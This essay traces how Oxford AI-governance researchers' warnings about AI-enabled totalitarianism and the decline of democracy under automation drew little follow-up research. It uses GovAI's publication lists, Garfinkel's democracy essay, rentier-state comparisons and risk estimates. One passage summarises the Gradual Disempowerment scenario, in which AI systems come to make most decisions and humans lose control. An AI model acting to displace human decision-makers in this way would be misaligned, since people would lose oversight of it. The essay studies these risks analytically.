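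The writers almost certainly knew about the subject. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, had estimated the risk of stable totalitarianism for 80,000 Hours. The writing group included two researchers from Forethought, which has published work on AI-enabled coups, and Dafoe and Garfinkel were among the informal reviewers. Bengio and colleagues limited this edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and left some broader social questions to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. They made no policy recommendations, so they did not assign responsibility for any of the eight risks. But if a government divided the work among its ministries by following their section headings, no ministry would be responsible for preventing a coup.

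## Would democracy survive if workers were no longer needed?

A country could also lose its democracy without a coup, if the people who own its wealth no longer needed anyone else's work. Garfinkel (2021) argued in *Is democracy a fad?* that democracy will probably recede within the next several centuries, and that automation is one reason to expect this. He published the essay on his personal blog, thanked Dafoe for conversations about the politics of AI, and warned that he hadn't read that much about democracy.

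### Two centuries out of fifty

States have existed for about 5,000 years, and until 200 years ago nearly all of them were dictatorships. Garfinkel counts a state as a proper democracy if its most important officials are elected, at least indirectly, a large share of the people can vote, and votes are counted more or less accurately and equally. A few small Greek states came close to meeting this definition for a couple of centuries before their democracy died out.

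Garfinkel first asked what we should expect if we looked only at the trend toward democracy. Egyptians mummified their dead for about 3,000 years, but some customs disappear after two centuries. Witch-hunting took off in Europe early in the sixteenth century, killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people, and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. Two hundred years of democracy are therefore weak evidence about the next thousand. One reader replied that Garfinkel had not counted how many such trends reverse, and that his "often" could mean one in twenty.

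How rare democracy has been also depends on how it is defined. The political scientist David Stasavage, whose history of democracy Garfinkel used, describes many earlier societies in which councils limited what rulers could do. Keane, in *Book review*, reports that Stasavage treats this early democracy as the "natural" form of government, which autocracy later replaced. Keane also complains that Stasavage never properly defines autocracy. If councils count, democracy is much older than Garfinkel's trend suggests. But according to Stasavage, early democracy declined as societies grew larger, moving away became harder, and rulers found new ways to monitor what people produced. AI could make this monitoring even easier.

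### Why elites gave people the vote

Garfinkel explained the recent spread of democracy using a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In it, a ruling elite shares power when repressing the public would leave it worse off than giving way. Repression is expensive and may end in revolution, while under democracy the elite must pay whatever taxes the voters choose.

Industry made democracy less frightening for the rich. A revolutionary government can divide a landowner's fields among the farmers without losing much of the harvest. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gained from some policies voters wanted, such as free schools, because they needed educated workers.

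At the same time, industry made repression more dangerous. Workers lived close together in cities, where a crowd could gather quickly. Governments needed mass armies, and men could resist conscription until they got something in return. A strike at one factory could stop production at many others.

The theory also explains why elites gave people votes instead of money. If a crowd can threaten the palace only one year in ten, the king has no reason to keep a promise of generous payments once the crowd has gone home, so people can count on the money only in the years when they can threaten him. If they can vote, they can choose the taxes every year.

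### When repression becomes cheaper

The table uses invented numbers to show how automation could reverse the elite's choice. The elite has an income of 100. If it represses the public, it pays for police and soldiers and loses production to strikes and unrest. If it accepts democracy, it pays 30 in taxes, but today it gets 10 back because part of the money makes its workers more productive.

| | Police and soldiers | Lost production | Total cost of repression | Cost of democracy | Cheaper choice |
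|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 15 | 25 | 40 | 20 | Democracy |
| Machines replace only police and soldiers | 5 | 25 | 30 | 20 | Democracy |
| Machines replace only other workers | 15 | 0 | 15 | 30 | Repression |
| Machines replace everyone | 5 | 0 | 5 | 30 | Repression |

In this example, robot police alone do not make repression worthwhile, because the elite still loses too much when people stop working. Automating ordinary work makes it worthwhile even with human police, because strikes no longer hurt the elite and schools no longer pay for themselves. Robot police alone would be enough if the elite lost 10 instead of 25 from unrest whenever it still needed workers.

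Garfinkel thought that democracy might also come to cost the elite more, because voters might demand far more redistribution. Without wages, most people would live on welfare and a few on their investments. The gap between them would be wide and plainly unrelated to merit, and taking from the rich would disrupt production less than it does now.

He expected these effects only from something close to complete automation. If people ate only cheese sandwiches, for example, and machines made the cheese, sandwiches would become cheaper, people would buy more of them, and bakeries would hire more workers. Once machines baked the bread too, nobody would need to hire anyone. So workers might have more bargaining power than ever shortly before they lose it, which would make the danger easy to miss.

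Garfinkel also saw ways automation could help democracy. Machines could count votes and enforce the law in ways that are hard to tamper with, although similar machines could protect a dictatorship. A very rich elite also might not mind losing half its wealth. In the table, greater wealth doesn't change which choice is cheaper, so an elite that cared only about money would still choose repression. But if its members hardly cared about the money, even a slight dislike of shooting people might stop them. Epsilon-magnanimity rests on this hope, which depends just as much on the character of those in charge.

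### How sure was he?

Garfinkel imagined a world a thousand years in the future in which at least a million people exist and still largely govern themselves. He first gave an 80 per cent chance that a substantially smaller share of them would live in proper democracies than people did in 2021. After reading the comments, he lowered it to 65 per cent and called the figure mostly made up.

He based his estimate mainly on how rare democracy has been, and less on the argument about automation. He thought his stories about automation might be nonsense, and that without them future economic change was at best about as likely to help democracy as to harm it. He was more hopeful about the nearer future. He gave a 70 per cent chance that the average country would score higher for democracy in 2050 than in 2021, and saw no sign that automation was already playing a major part in democratic decline.

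He was not necessarily predicting misery. He remarked that the average person in Hanoi, under a one-party government, does not feel that they are living through a catastrophe. His argument also does not explain totalitarianism well. An elite that needs nothing from the public has less reason to share power with it, but also less reason to care what people believe or do at home, and might neglect them. The elite would not need a single leader, since a few thousand owners of machines could govern together.

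### Other explanations of democracy

If democracy spread for other reasons, automation may matter less. Garfinkel acknowledged that Acemoglu and Robinson's theory cannot by itself explain why India has long been a democracy and China has not. He also mentioned a rival theory by the political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels, in which newly rich people with little political power supported democracy because they were more afraid of the government seizing their property than of poor voters.

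This motive could survive automation, because the owner of a robot factory would still want protection from a president who might seize his property. But he could get it from independent courts and a parliament elected only by people like himself. Ansell and Samuels's theory therefore gives some reason to expect limits on rulers to last, and less reason to expect everyone to keep the vote.

One of Garfinkel's readers argued that democracies spread because they fought better than their rivals. If part of that advantage came from having many willing soldiers and taxpayers, automation would weaken it. A cultural explanation is more hopeful, since people who value self-government might defend it even after they stopped working. Garfinkel replied in effect that cultures change too, and that a wave of enthusiasm for democracy could pass like others before it.

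### What oil states suggest

Governments funded mainly by oil, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a partial test because they need relatively little from taxpayers. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), uses them as a model of what AI could do to every country. It cites a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

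Drago and Laine also quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services and cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor.

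Neither population could vote its ruler out, so the comparison is about welfare, not democracy. Eibl and Hertog think that how much rulers spend on the public depends on the threats they see to their survival. If they are right, a ruler whose machines could put down any revolt would have less reason to spend as Oman's did.

Norway gets about 30 per cent of its government revenue from oil and is still a strong democracy, with a national fund worth more than $300,000 per person. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo, another of the essays' examples, differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. That is a fair objection to comparing two countries, but Masi and Ricciuti compared many more. Even so, countries that were democratic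 before they found oil may have had other advantages.

Comparing AI with oil could understate or overstate the danger. Rulers of oil states still need people to serve as soldiers and officials, and Drago and Laine point out that oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. Full automation would remove both constraints. On the other hand, many countries found oil when they were poor and badly governed, while some of the countries leading in AI are rich democracies that have more in common with Norway.

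Drago and Laine suggest a warning sign, which anyone can check, based on the share of government revenue that comes from company taxes. In 2022, this share averaged 11.5 per cent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine expect it to rise towards the levels of oil states as AI companies replace workers as a source of tax. But one of the countries they use for comparison is Norway, which is a democracy, so a high share would not show that a democracy was failing.

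### Who controls the machines at the start?

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory assumes an elite that already controls the police. In an existing democracy, an elected government controls them, and voters can tax the owners of AI before the owners can repress anyone. The table therefore shows what an elite would prefer, but the elite would have to gain control of the state before it could act on that preference.

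Democratic habits may also outlast the conditions that produced them. A reader of Garfinkel's essay pointed out that once a democracy is well established, political parties, soldiers and ordinary citizens adapt to it, and it becomes hard to dismantle. Garfinkel doubted that habit alone would preserve democracy for centuries. But a few decades might be enough for voters to secure part ownership of the machines.

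Dafoe's argument was about surveillance and robot soldiers. In Garfinkel's, people can lose their bargaining power without anyone watching them or taking it from them, because a strike no longer hurts. Divided keys and limits on surveillance would not restore that power. For democracy to end, though, someone must still take away people's votes, or the votes must stop mattering.

### The argument returns in 2025

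Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* how votes could stop mattering. They argue that people influence governments, economies and cultures deliberately, as when they vote or choose what to buy, and also by being needed. A state that depends on its people for taxes, soldiers and officials cannot treat them too badly. AI could remove this dependence, which would weaken people's deliberate influence too. Elections might continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones meant. Citizens would find it harder and harder to understand the laws or challenge them.

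This can happen without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. The companies and states that rely less on people then use their influence to speed up the change, for example by lobbying against regulation.

The paper also identifies a problem with the obvious remedy, which is for the government to tax AI and pay everyone an income. The government would no longer rely on people for revenue, so they would lose economic influence over it, and their reliance on it for income would give it economic influence over them. A Windfall Clause would have a similar weakness, except that people would rely on a company or a trust instead of the government.

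Garfinkel assumed that humans would still make political decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think that even the elite could lose control, as AI systems make more of the decisions and the economy serves purposes that no human chose. In the worst case, people could not afford land, energy or food, and might die out. This claim is much larger than Garfinkel's and requires more to happen. The owners of the machines would have to let themselves lose power, and governments would have to keep failing to respond as conditions worsened.

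Drago and Laine are closer to Garfinkel, because they mainly expect power to stay with states, companies and rich people. They think whoever owns capital when AI replaces labour will keep their advantage permanently, since money will buy superhuman work in any field and nobody will be able to rise through talent. In the terms of the Oxford paper on policy desiderata, they predict concentration without permutation. Kulveit and colleagues cite a contrary argument by Beren Millidge, who observed that England's landed aristocracy held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

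The remedies differ as well. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them, and to give ordinary people control over AI of their own. They would also strengthen democratic institutions and society's defences against AI disasters, partly because fear of such disasters leads to calls for central control. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and taxing AI revenue. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the more reason people have to evade it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence.

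### Replies to the new versions

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. AI development depends on chip factories and power stations, which need investment, trade and public order. Mass poverty or unrest could disrupt all of these. A slowdown would give people time to respond, but it might not last if a few governments or companies could protect what they needed.

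The commenter who objected to the comparison between Norway and Congo also complained that the essays seemed to assume that AI would stop improving when it could do every job but was not yet dangerous, and that a handful of actors would control systems of roughly equal ability. If AI went straight on to become far more capable than people, the bargaining between rich and poor might hardly matter. Garfinkel had likewise conceded that his own argument might apply only to a short period before the world became unrecognisable.

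There is little direct evidence on either side so far. Kulveit and colleagues report that American workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, so by that measure the change they fear had not begun when they wrote. One would expect this if the argument were wrong, but also if workers lose their bargaining power only when automation is nearly complete.

### Did they know the Oxford work?

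Kulveit and colleagues cite Bostrom on existential risk and superintelligence, Dafoe's 2015 article on how far technology determines history, and a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that Dafoe and Garfinkel wrote with many others. They do not cite "Is Democracy a Fad?", the 2018 agenda, or Acemoglu and Robinson, although their argument about states is very close to Garfinkel's.

When discussing oil states, Drago and Laine cite Acemoglu and Robinson but do not mention Garfinkel. They link their idea to *Gradual Disempowerment* and to Forethought's report on coups. Drago had named the idea in an earlier post, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, where he credited an essay Laine published on 28 December 2024.

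The Oxford work may still have reached these later writers through conversation. Kulveit and colleagues thank Carl Shulman, whom Dafoe had also thanked in his agenda. Stephen Clare, who had written about stable totalitarianism for 80,000 Hours, reviewed early drafts of Drago and Laine's essays. The citations don't show whether the writers learned the argument this way or worked it out themselves.

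## How much research followed the warnings before 2023?

Research on AI governance grew quickly after Dafoe published his agenda, but very little of GovAI's share was about the danger he had listed first. The exact amount depends on what counts as follow-up. Here, it includes only works whose main question is how AI could concentrate power, within one country or worldwide, or how to prevent that.

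### One work in 95

GovAI's annual reports for 2018 to 2021 list about 95 pieces of writing by its staff and affiliates, including papers, reports, a doctoral thesis, replies to government consultations, newspaper articles and forum posts. The figure leaves out talks, podcasts, courses, reading lists and newsletters, and a work listed in two years counts once. GovAI did not sort its publications this way, so the count is the author's own. Someone else might reach a slightly different total, for example by treating a long report and the short conference paper drawn from it as one work.

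Garfinkel's essay on the future of democracy is the only text on the lists that fits the definition of follow-up, and it fits only loosely, because automation was just one of his reasons for expecting democracy to recede. The essay is also one of the five texts in which the Oxford authors raised the problem, and if it counts as a warning, the lists contain no follow-up. The agenda, the desiderata paper and the article on structural risk are also on the lists, but they are warnings.

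Another 19 works deal with neighbouring subjects.

| Subject | Works | Why the main question is different |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains economically from AI, including the Windfall Clause | 5 | It concerns income more than control |
| Who owns or controls AI technology | 4 | It concerns patents, competition law or the history of earlier technologies |
| Privacy and cryptography | 4 | It concerns how to use data without exposing people |
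| International control of dangerous technology | 3 | It concerns whether central authority could prevent other disasters |
| Shifts of power between states | 2 | It concerns which country takes the lead, not whether it could rule the rest |
| Malicious uses of AI | 1 | It concerns attackers of every kind |

Counting all of these would raise the total to 20, or 21 per cent.

A few studies came close to the subject of the warnings. In her doctoral thesis, which GovAI listed in 2019, Jade Leung studied how control over aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography changed hands as each matured, and what this might mean for AI. In 2020 O'Keefe examined whether national security concerns had affected how the United States applied its antitrust laws. This matters because a dominant company can ask a government to protect it as a national asset. Mark Zuckerberg had prepared that argument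 for Congress in case anyone proposed breaking up Facebook.

Garfinkel's 2020 essay "The Case for Privacy Optimism" deals directly with surveillance. According to GovAI's summary, he argued that people have gained privacy from family, friends and neighbours while losing it to institutions, and that the gain may make up for the loss. That may be true of how free people feel from day to day, but it is less reassuring about tyranny, because a government can imprison people, which is worse than the embarrassment a neighbour can cause by reading their letters.

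The lists are incomplete. In 2018 GovAI described only "some of the biggest pieces" of its research, and the next year it mentioned internal documents by Garfinkel that it had shared with Open Philanthropy but not published. The count also omits the rest of FHI and stops at the end of 2021. It therefore excludes the work covered in GovAI's *Annual Report 2022*, and the group may have taken up the subject that year.

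GovAI's members published almost nothing on the subject, but the group showed more interest in it at its events. In 2020 it held webinars with Margaret Roberts on what censorship means for AI and with Carles Boix on how technological change affects democratic capitalism. In 2021 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, spoke about using technology to involve citizens in government. GovAI's members therefore knew people who worked on these questions.

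### What GovAI wrote about instead

GovAI did pursue other parts of the agenda. For example, Dafoe had asked what one could learn from the failed American proposals of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology. In 2021 he and Waqar Zaidi published a report on this question, which GovAI summarised. They found that radical plans for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens people's existence, but that the support may be fragile and cynical.

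About 20 of the 95 works are mainly about war, diplomacy or rivalry between states, and several others are about China. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Jeffrey Ding compared China's AI strategy with its earlier plans for science and technology. He linked Chinese policy to drivers of AI progress such as hardware, data and talented scientists, and devised an index to measure any country's AI potential. GovAI wrote that he also discussed what China's ambitions could mean for "social governance", safety, national security and economic development. By the end of 2019, his newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI had more than 6,000 subscribers. Ding's main subject was China's ability to compete, not whether AI helps its government suppress protest, which Beraja and colleagues later studied.

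Another nine works are about opinion surveys. In GovAI's largest public survey, Baobao Zhang and Dafoe questioned 2,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov about automation at work, international cooperation, whom they trusted to develop and regulate AI, and which problems seemed most important. In a later article, Zhang wrote that an overwhelming majority wanted careful management of AI but disagreed about how to regulate it. Her examples, according to GovAI, were police use of facial recognition, social-media algorithms and lethal autonomous weapons. Dafoe had named similar technologies as tools of totalitarian control, but surveys can only measure public opinion of such tools, which a dictator might ignore.

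GovAI also listed a 2021 survey on existential risk scenarios by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett. The survey falls outside the definition because it covered existential risk from AI in general.

Much of the remaining work was about how AI researchers and companies should behave. In a 2019 study of technical standards, Peter Cihon noted that two international bodies, ISO and the IEEE, were already drafting standards for AI, but that leading laboratories interested in safety were not taking part. Toby Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS began to require authors to describe the wider effects of their work, and members of GovAI helped write a guide for them. GovAI reported that the guide was viewed more than 14,000 times, which exceeded the number of abstracts submitted to the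 conference.

GovAI also worked on compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI systems. Heim and Anderljung's *Future of Compute Review* (2022) was GovAI's response to a British call for evidence on compute. Compute could matter for concentrated power because whoever controls the largest computers may be able to keep others from building the most capable systems. But a government could also regulate compute for other reasons, such as preventing accidents.

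Some of these projects led to new institutions. A paper on how AI systems could cooperate, which Dafoe wrote mostly with researchers at DeepMind, resulted in a foundation with $15 million to spend. The Windfall Clause inspired an initiative on shared prosperity at the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and other organisations. GovAI reported nothing similar for the warning about totalitarianism. When the University of Oxford described FHI's AI research for the 2021 national assessment, it named the Windfall Clause, the report on malicious use and the desiderata chapter, but didn't mention totalitarianism.

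### Dafoe's second introduction to the field

Dafoe himself gave totalitarianism less prominence in 2022, when he wrote the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. He described four groups of extreme risk, as he had in his 2018 research agenda, but renamed the first from "robust totalitarianism" to "Inequality, turbulence, and authoritarianism". He mentioned totalitarianism only in the last sentence about that group, where he wrote that the same four technologies he had named in 2018 could make it more robust. He had also warned of "reinforced totalitarianism" in the agenda's abstract, but he left the subject out of the chapter's abstract and stressed competition between great powers.

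His argument had improved, though. In the agenda he had barely explained how a democracy would fall. He now suggested that workers might lose their share of income, which would reduce the relative equality that supports democracy. AI that filters what people read could also divide them and make them easier to manipulate. Shocks like these could destabilise a society and give rise to "radical alternatives", as earlier technological revolutions had.

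Dafoe also discussed how information affects coups, which often succeed or fail depending on when the incumbent hears of them. If AI helped a ruler detect plots sooner, it would protect him against his own officers as well as the public. This partly fills a gap in the agenda, which said little about rivals inside a regime. But an elected president could use the same warning to stop a coup against a democracy.

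Dafoe also pointed out that when software makes a decision instead of an official, politicians can inspect and change how it is made. He thought people might come to see the time before AI as one in which police officers, teachers and managers had a good deal of autonomy. A police officer can decide to overlook a banned leaflet, for instance, but not if a camera identifies the person carrying it and software issues the fine. Rulers could therefore stop facing this kind of quiet resistance long before they had robot soldiers.

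Even so, Dafoe thought it was too early to say whether AI would strengthen the state, weaken it or transform it. He also wrote that research on "digital authoritarianism" needed to be matched by a positive programme for using AI to strengthen liberal institutions.

Dafoe devoted about a quarter of the chapter to great-power rivalry, and analysed it in much more detail. In one model, two states race for a prize by accepting more and more risk until one of them gives up. If a leader thinks winning would be as much better than the present as a nuclear war would be worse, then on the usual simplifying assumptions that leader should accept up to a 33 per cent chance of such a war. Dafoe then explained why a real race might be worse. For example, leaders may be overconfident or misjudge how much risk the other side is taking. He offered no comparable model of how a regime might entrench itself.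 In this part of the chapter, global totalitarianism appears as a possible side effect of setting up a world authority to end the rivalry.

### A problem with nobody working on it full time

The EA Forum's entry on totalitarianism says that nobody has analysed in detail how AI would affect the risk of robust totalitarianism, and that even the general literature on the subject is very small. In June 2020 Arden Koehler included stable totalitarianism in a list of problems beyond the priorities at the time of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. By 2022 the organisation rated it a "potential highest priority area", meaning that further study might show it to be one of the world's most important problems.

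In 2024, six years after Dafoe's warning, 80,000 Hours published a full profile of stable totalitarianism that quoted the warning and ranked the problem as an "emerging challenge". The organisation did not know of anybody whose work focused entirely on it. Some people may have worked on it part-time, since most researchers divide their time between several subjects.

How neglected the problem looks depends on which spending one counts. 80,000 Hours estimated that think tanks and research institutes spend between $10 million and $100 million a year on protecting democratic institutions, which should make totalitarian states less likely. One could also count part of NATO's military spending, which was almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, since its members have good reason to resist a totalitarian superpower. But 80,000 Hours thought that almost none of these institutions were considering the worst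 case, in which a technological breakthrough brings back large-scale conquest and allows a regime to lock itself in.

The profile estimates the risk over roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses: a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody then tries to achieve it, and a 5 per cent chance that they succeed.

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003, or about 1 in 320.

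Clare's figures for the same organisation had come to about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundred times less. The estimates differ this much because all the inputs are guesses, and small changes in several of them can together change the result a lot. Research might narrow the range, for instance by showing how reliably a ruler could make AI systems follow his instructions after his death.

An older estimate appeared in 2008, in the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism for a book that Bostrom co-edited. Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one. This 250-fold difference was an obvious starting point for research on the dangers of stabilisation, and it was available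 ten years before the agenda.

### Research that did not need the warning

GovAI produced little research on the subject, but scholars elsewhere were studying it. Dafoe cited Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole's 2019 work on digital authoritarianism and Boix's work on the economic foundations of democracy. Political scientists have studied dictatorships, censorship and democratic collapse for generations, and they would probably have examined what digital technology does for authoritarian governments without warnings from Oxford.

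Some of that research counts as work on AI and concentrated power under the definition used here, though the Oxford texts may not have influenced it. Beraja and colleagues observed that this research had not progressed very far by 2023.

Research on existing governments also can't settle whether a regime could last for thousands of years. The most extensive discussion of this that 80,000 Hours had seen was *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman.

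## Why did the warnings lead to so little research?

Dafoe explained the field's priorities in his agenda and in talks and interviews in 2017 and 2018, before anyone could have noticed that research on totalitarianism was missing. His statements show what he thought important at the time but not what caused the gap, so the causes suggested here are inferences.

He came closest to explaining this in the podcast interview that Wiblin and Harris published in May 2018. He blamed the field's slow progress on a lack of time rather than the difficulty of the problems. He and his colleagues were busy building a community and speaking at events, and he said people had many ideas that nobody had written up. But GovAI's staff and affiliates produced about 95 works by the end of 2021, and a lack of time doesn't explain why at most one of them was about AI and concentrated power, unless that subject takes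 unusually long to study.

### Races came first

In the agenda, Dafoe wrote that questions about domestic politics, including surveillance and repression, were generally "less relevant to short timelines", such as artificial general intelligence arriving within ten years. He gave no reason, but presumably he thought that forms of government change slowly and that very capable machines might arrive before the change mattered.

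On Dafoe's own figures, this was a small discount. The median AI researcher in the survey he cited gave about a 10 per cent chance that machines would be better than people at every task within a decade, and about 25 per cent within two. Dafoe warned that such forecasts were not especially reliable, but if they were right, there was about a 90 per cent chance that the remark would not apply. Someone might still have concentrated on early arrival because it would leave the least time to prepare.

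GovAI's list of publications provides better evidence against this explanation. Dafoe's remark covered his whole section on domestic politics, which also dealt with public opinion and redistribution. Yet GovAI published nine works about opinion surveys and five about who gains economically from AI. The low ranking of that part of the agenda therefore does not by itself explain why GovAI's members did not write about dictatorship.

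Dafoe also called ideal governance, which deals with protecting institutions from totalitarian capture, the "least developed" area of the agenda. He meant that he and others had done little work on it, but he thought its findings would be crucial for advising companies and countries. He wanted good principles built into institutions early, while the stakes were still fairly low.

The evidence that Dafoe gave priority to international races is much stronger. He began his 2017 talk with a chart of deaths in war, in which the two world wars far exceeded all others. He extrapolated from this pattern to argue that most of the expected harm from war comes from wars that would kill a billion people or more, although no such war has happened. He then described a conjecture that AI alignment might not be very hard if developers had enough time to test a system before using it, but a race would take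 away that time.

A race therefore risked causing both of the disasters that worried him most, a great war and a misaligned superintelligence. Tyranny was not as central to his argument. His list of the subjects that people in AI strategy thought about included races, military uses of AI, economic competition between countries, and the governance of AI itself, but not totalitarian rule.

Dafoe mentioned it more often the following year. In *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), the abstract of a talk at Stanford that January, he listed "reinforced authoritarianism" among the extreme challenges. But of the conflicts that AI might cause, he singled out an international arms race. In an interview with the *Journal of International Affairs*, he recommended studying failures of international cooperation, such as the 1946 plan for nuclear control, but warned that the lessons might not transfer to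 AI.

Dafoe put this most clearly in the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast from the end of August 2018, when he was publishing the agenda. He called the race "the most important issue for us to be thinking about" over the coming decades. He said that if people solved it, they would be much more likely to develop beneficial AI, which would help solve all the other problems.

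In the same podcast he also said that the fundamental problem of politics is how to build a powerful state that does not abuse its power, and that AI was giving states much stronger tools for surveillance and coercion. He worried about weak democracies sliding into authoritarian rule, and thought even fairly secure ones might have to worry about shifts in power. But if a good outcome to the race would help with everything else, it made sense to work on the race first.

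This is the best-documented explanation, and it fits the 20 or so works that GovAI published on war, diplomacy and rivalry between states. It does not account for the other 75 or so. Dafoe's concern about races can explain why tyranny was not the group's main subject, but not why it also received less attention than technical standards or advice for conference paper authors.

### A danger without a project

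Dafoe's advice in the agenda may explain why the warnings led to so little research. He advised researchers to choose questions that were important, tractable and neglected, and that suited their own skills and interests. He thought a question was more likely to be tractable if the researcher had a well-defined plan, could study it in isolation, or could reduce it to facts that someone could settle.

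Robust totalitarianism did badly by this standard. Dafoe had not defined it, and he did not say who was most likely to seize power, how much control would be too much, or what anyone should do at that point. The Windfall Clause specified the actor (an AI company), the threshold (profits of about 1 per cent of world output) and the response (a contract), so a lawyer could start work on it immediately.

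In that interview, which Robert Wiblin conducted, Dafoe recommended looking for "modular" projects, meaning ones that a person could take on separately from the rest of the field. His examples included

- histories of international projects such as the physics laboratory CERN and the International Space Station;
- economic models of races;
- forecasts of technical progress;
- the design of institutions and constitutions;
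- surveys of public opinion.

Researchers could have studied protections against dictatorship under the heading of constitutional design, but none of the examples was about how a dictator might use AI.

The subject may also have looked less neglected than others. Dafoe thought a question was more likely to be neglected if it fell outside the interests of established academic fields, and political scientists had studied dictatorship for generations. A newcomer who followed his advice could reasonably have left the subject to them, although Dafoe also wrote that hardly anyone was applying political scientists' knowledge to AI.

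It was possible to find a project, however. Beraja and colleagues later measured how facial recognition affected protest in China, using records that began in 2014. GovAI could perhaps have attempted something similar, since Jeffrey Ding, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, worked there. But somebody first had to turn a broad fear about totalitarianism into a narrow question about police contracts and unrest. Carrick Flynn, who co-wrote the desiderata paper, called this kind of work "disentangling". Dafoe thought it was probably the field's highest priority, but that it was hard to get many people to do it at once.

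The lack of a definite project may explain why GovAI neglected tyranny, though no one there seems to have given that reason. Dafoe's remark that a lack of tractability was not holding up progress counts somewhat against this explanation, but he was talking about the whole field. The explanation fits what GovAI did publish, since a survey, a technical standard and a contract are all definite things a researcher can examine. It also explains why tyranny in particular was neglected, which a general shortage of time does not.

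### Which political scientists?

Dafoe wrote in the agenda that the field should make a substantial effort to recruit and learn from political scientists who study how to build good institutions, instead of "trying to reinvent good governance". He and several of his colleagues were political scientists, but he had built his career studying war. The scholars he thanked in the agenda included Kenneth Schultz, Duncan Snidal and Robert Trager, who all work on international relations. The group lacked people who had spent years studying how dictators gain and keep power.

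Recruiting political scientists of any kind was difficult. In his 2017 talk, Dafoe said that none of the doctoral students he had spoken to thought the dangers of AI were a crazy subject, but that their discipline "doesn't entirely support work on the future". When he presented the subject at Yale, someone asked how he would study it empirically. He told Wiblin that it is hard to run experiments on the future or to study it quantitatively, but that researchers should look where they expect to find the answers, not where it is easiest to look.

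These difficulties should have hindered research on future wars as much as research on dictatorship. If anything, dictatorship should have been easier to study, because governments were already using facial recognition and scholars could collect data on the results.

The way people in the field chose their subjects may matter more. Dafoe preferred to match each person with a problem that suited them rather than have everyone work on the single most important one, partly because he was not sure which problem that was. This is sensible in a new field, but it makes the research depend heavily on who joins. GovAI was small, and if none of its researchers had studied dictatorship, none was likely to choose it, even if they all agreed that it mattered.

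GovAI invited such specialists to its webinars, but a webinar takes only an afternoon, while changing subject may mean giving up several years of work that would have counted towards promotion. The shortage of specialists is therefore a fairly strong explanation for how little research followed. It probably also made the lack of a project worse, because an expert on censorship could have seen what to measure more quickly than an expert on war.

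### Did hopes for central control discourage research?

Some Oxford authors thought the world might need a central authority to prevent other disasters. People who hope to use a powerful institution may be slow to study how it could go wrong, or reluctant to supply arguments against it.

There is little evidence that support for central control discouraged research on tyranny. Bostrom and Dafoe both raised the danger of tyranny in the same works where they considered central control, and anyone who wanted such an authority had an extra reason to study how it could go wrong. GovAI's members also wrote little in favour of central control. Only three of the 95 works were about international control of dangerous technology.

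### Money and criticism

Another worry is that researchers avoided subjects that might upset the people who paid them. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) raised a version of this worry about the whole study of existential risk. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at FHI and Luke Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. They argued that the field had been dominated by a "techno-utopian approach", according to which a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value, failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and people have an overwhelming duty to prevent that.

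Cremer and Kemp thought that few people held this view, and that it was risky to let a small, wealthy minority decide which dangers mattered. They calculated that Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021, though not all of it was for existential risks. They also objected to Bostrom's surveillance scheme because an authoritarian state might take it over.

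Moral disagreement may also have led researchers to prefer studying extinction. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but people disagree about what makes a society good, and so about which future societies would be dystopias. Cremer and Kemp suggested that some scholars might stick to extinction for this reason. But they also suggested starting with dystopias that most moral theories would condemn, and a permanent world tyranny is an obvious candidate. Moral disagreement was therefore a weaker reason to avoid studying such a tyranny than to avoid comparing two tolerable futures.

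Cremer described the paper's reception in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, which was in its 28th version. According to Cremer, some reviewers tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Senior scholars had said privately that criticising leading figures in effective altruism could cost people their grants. Cremer added that she and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified.

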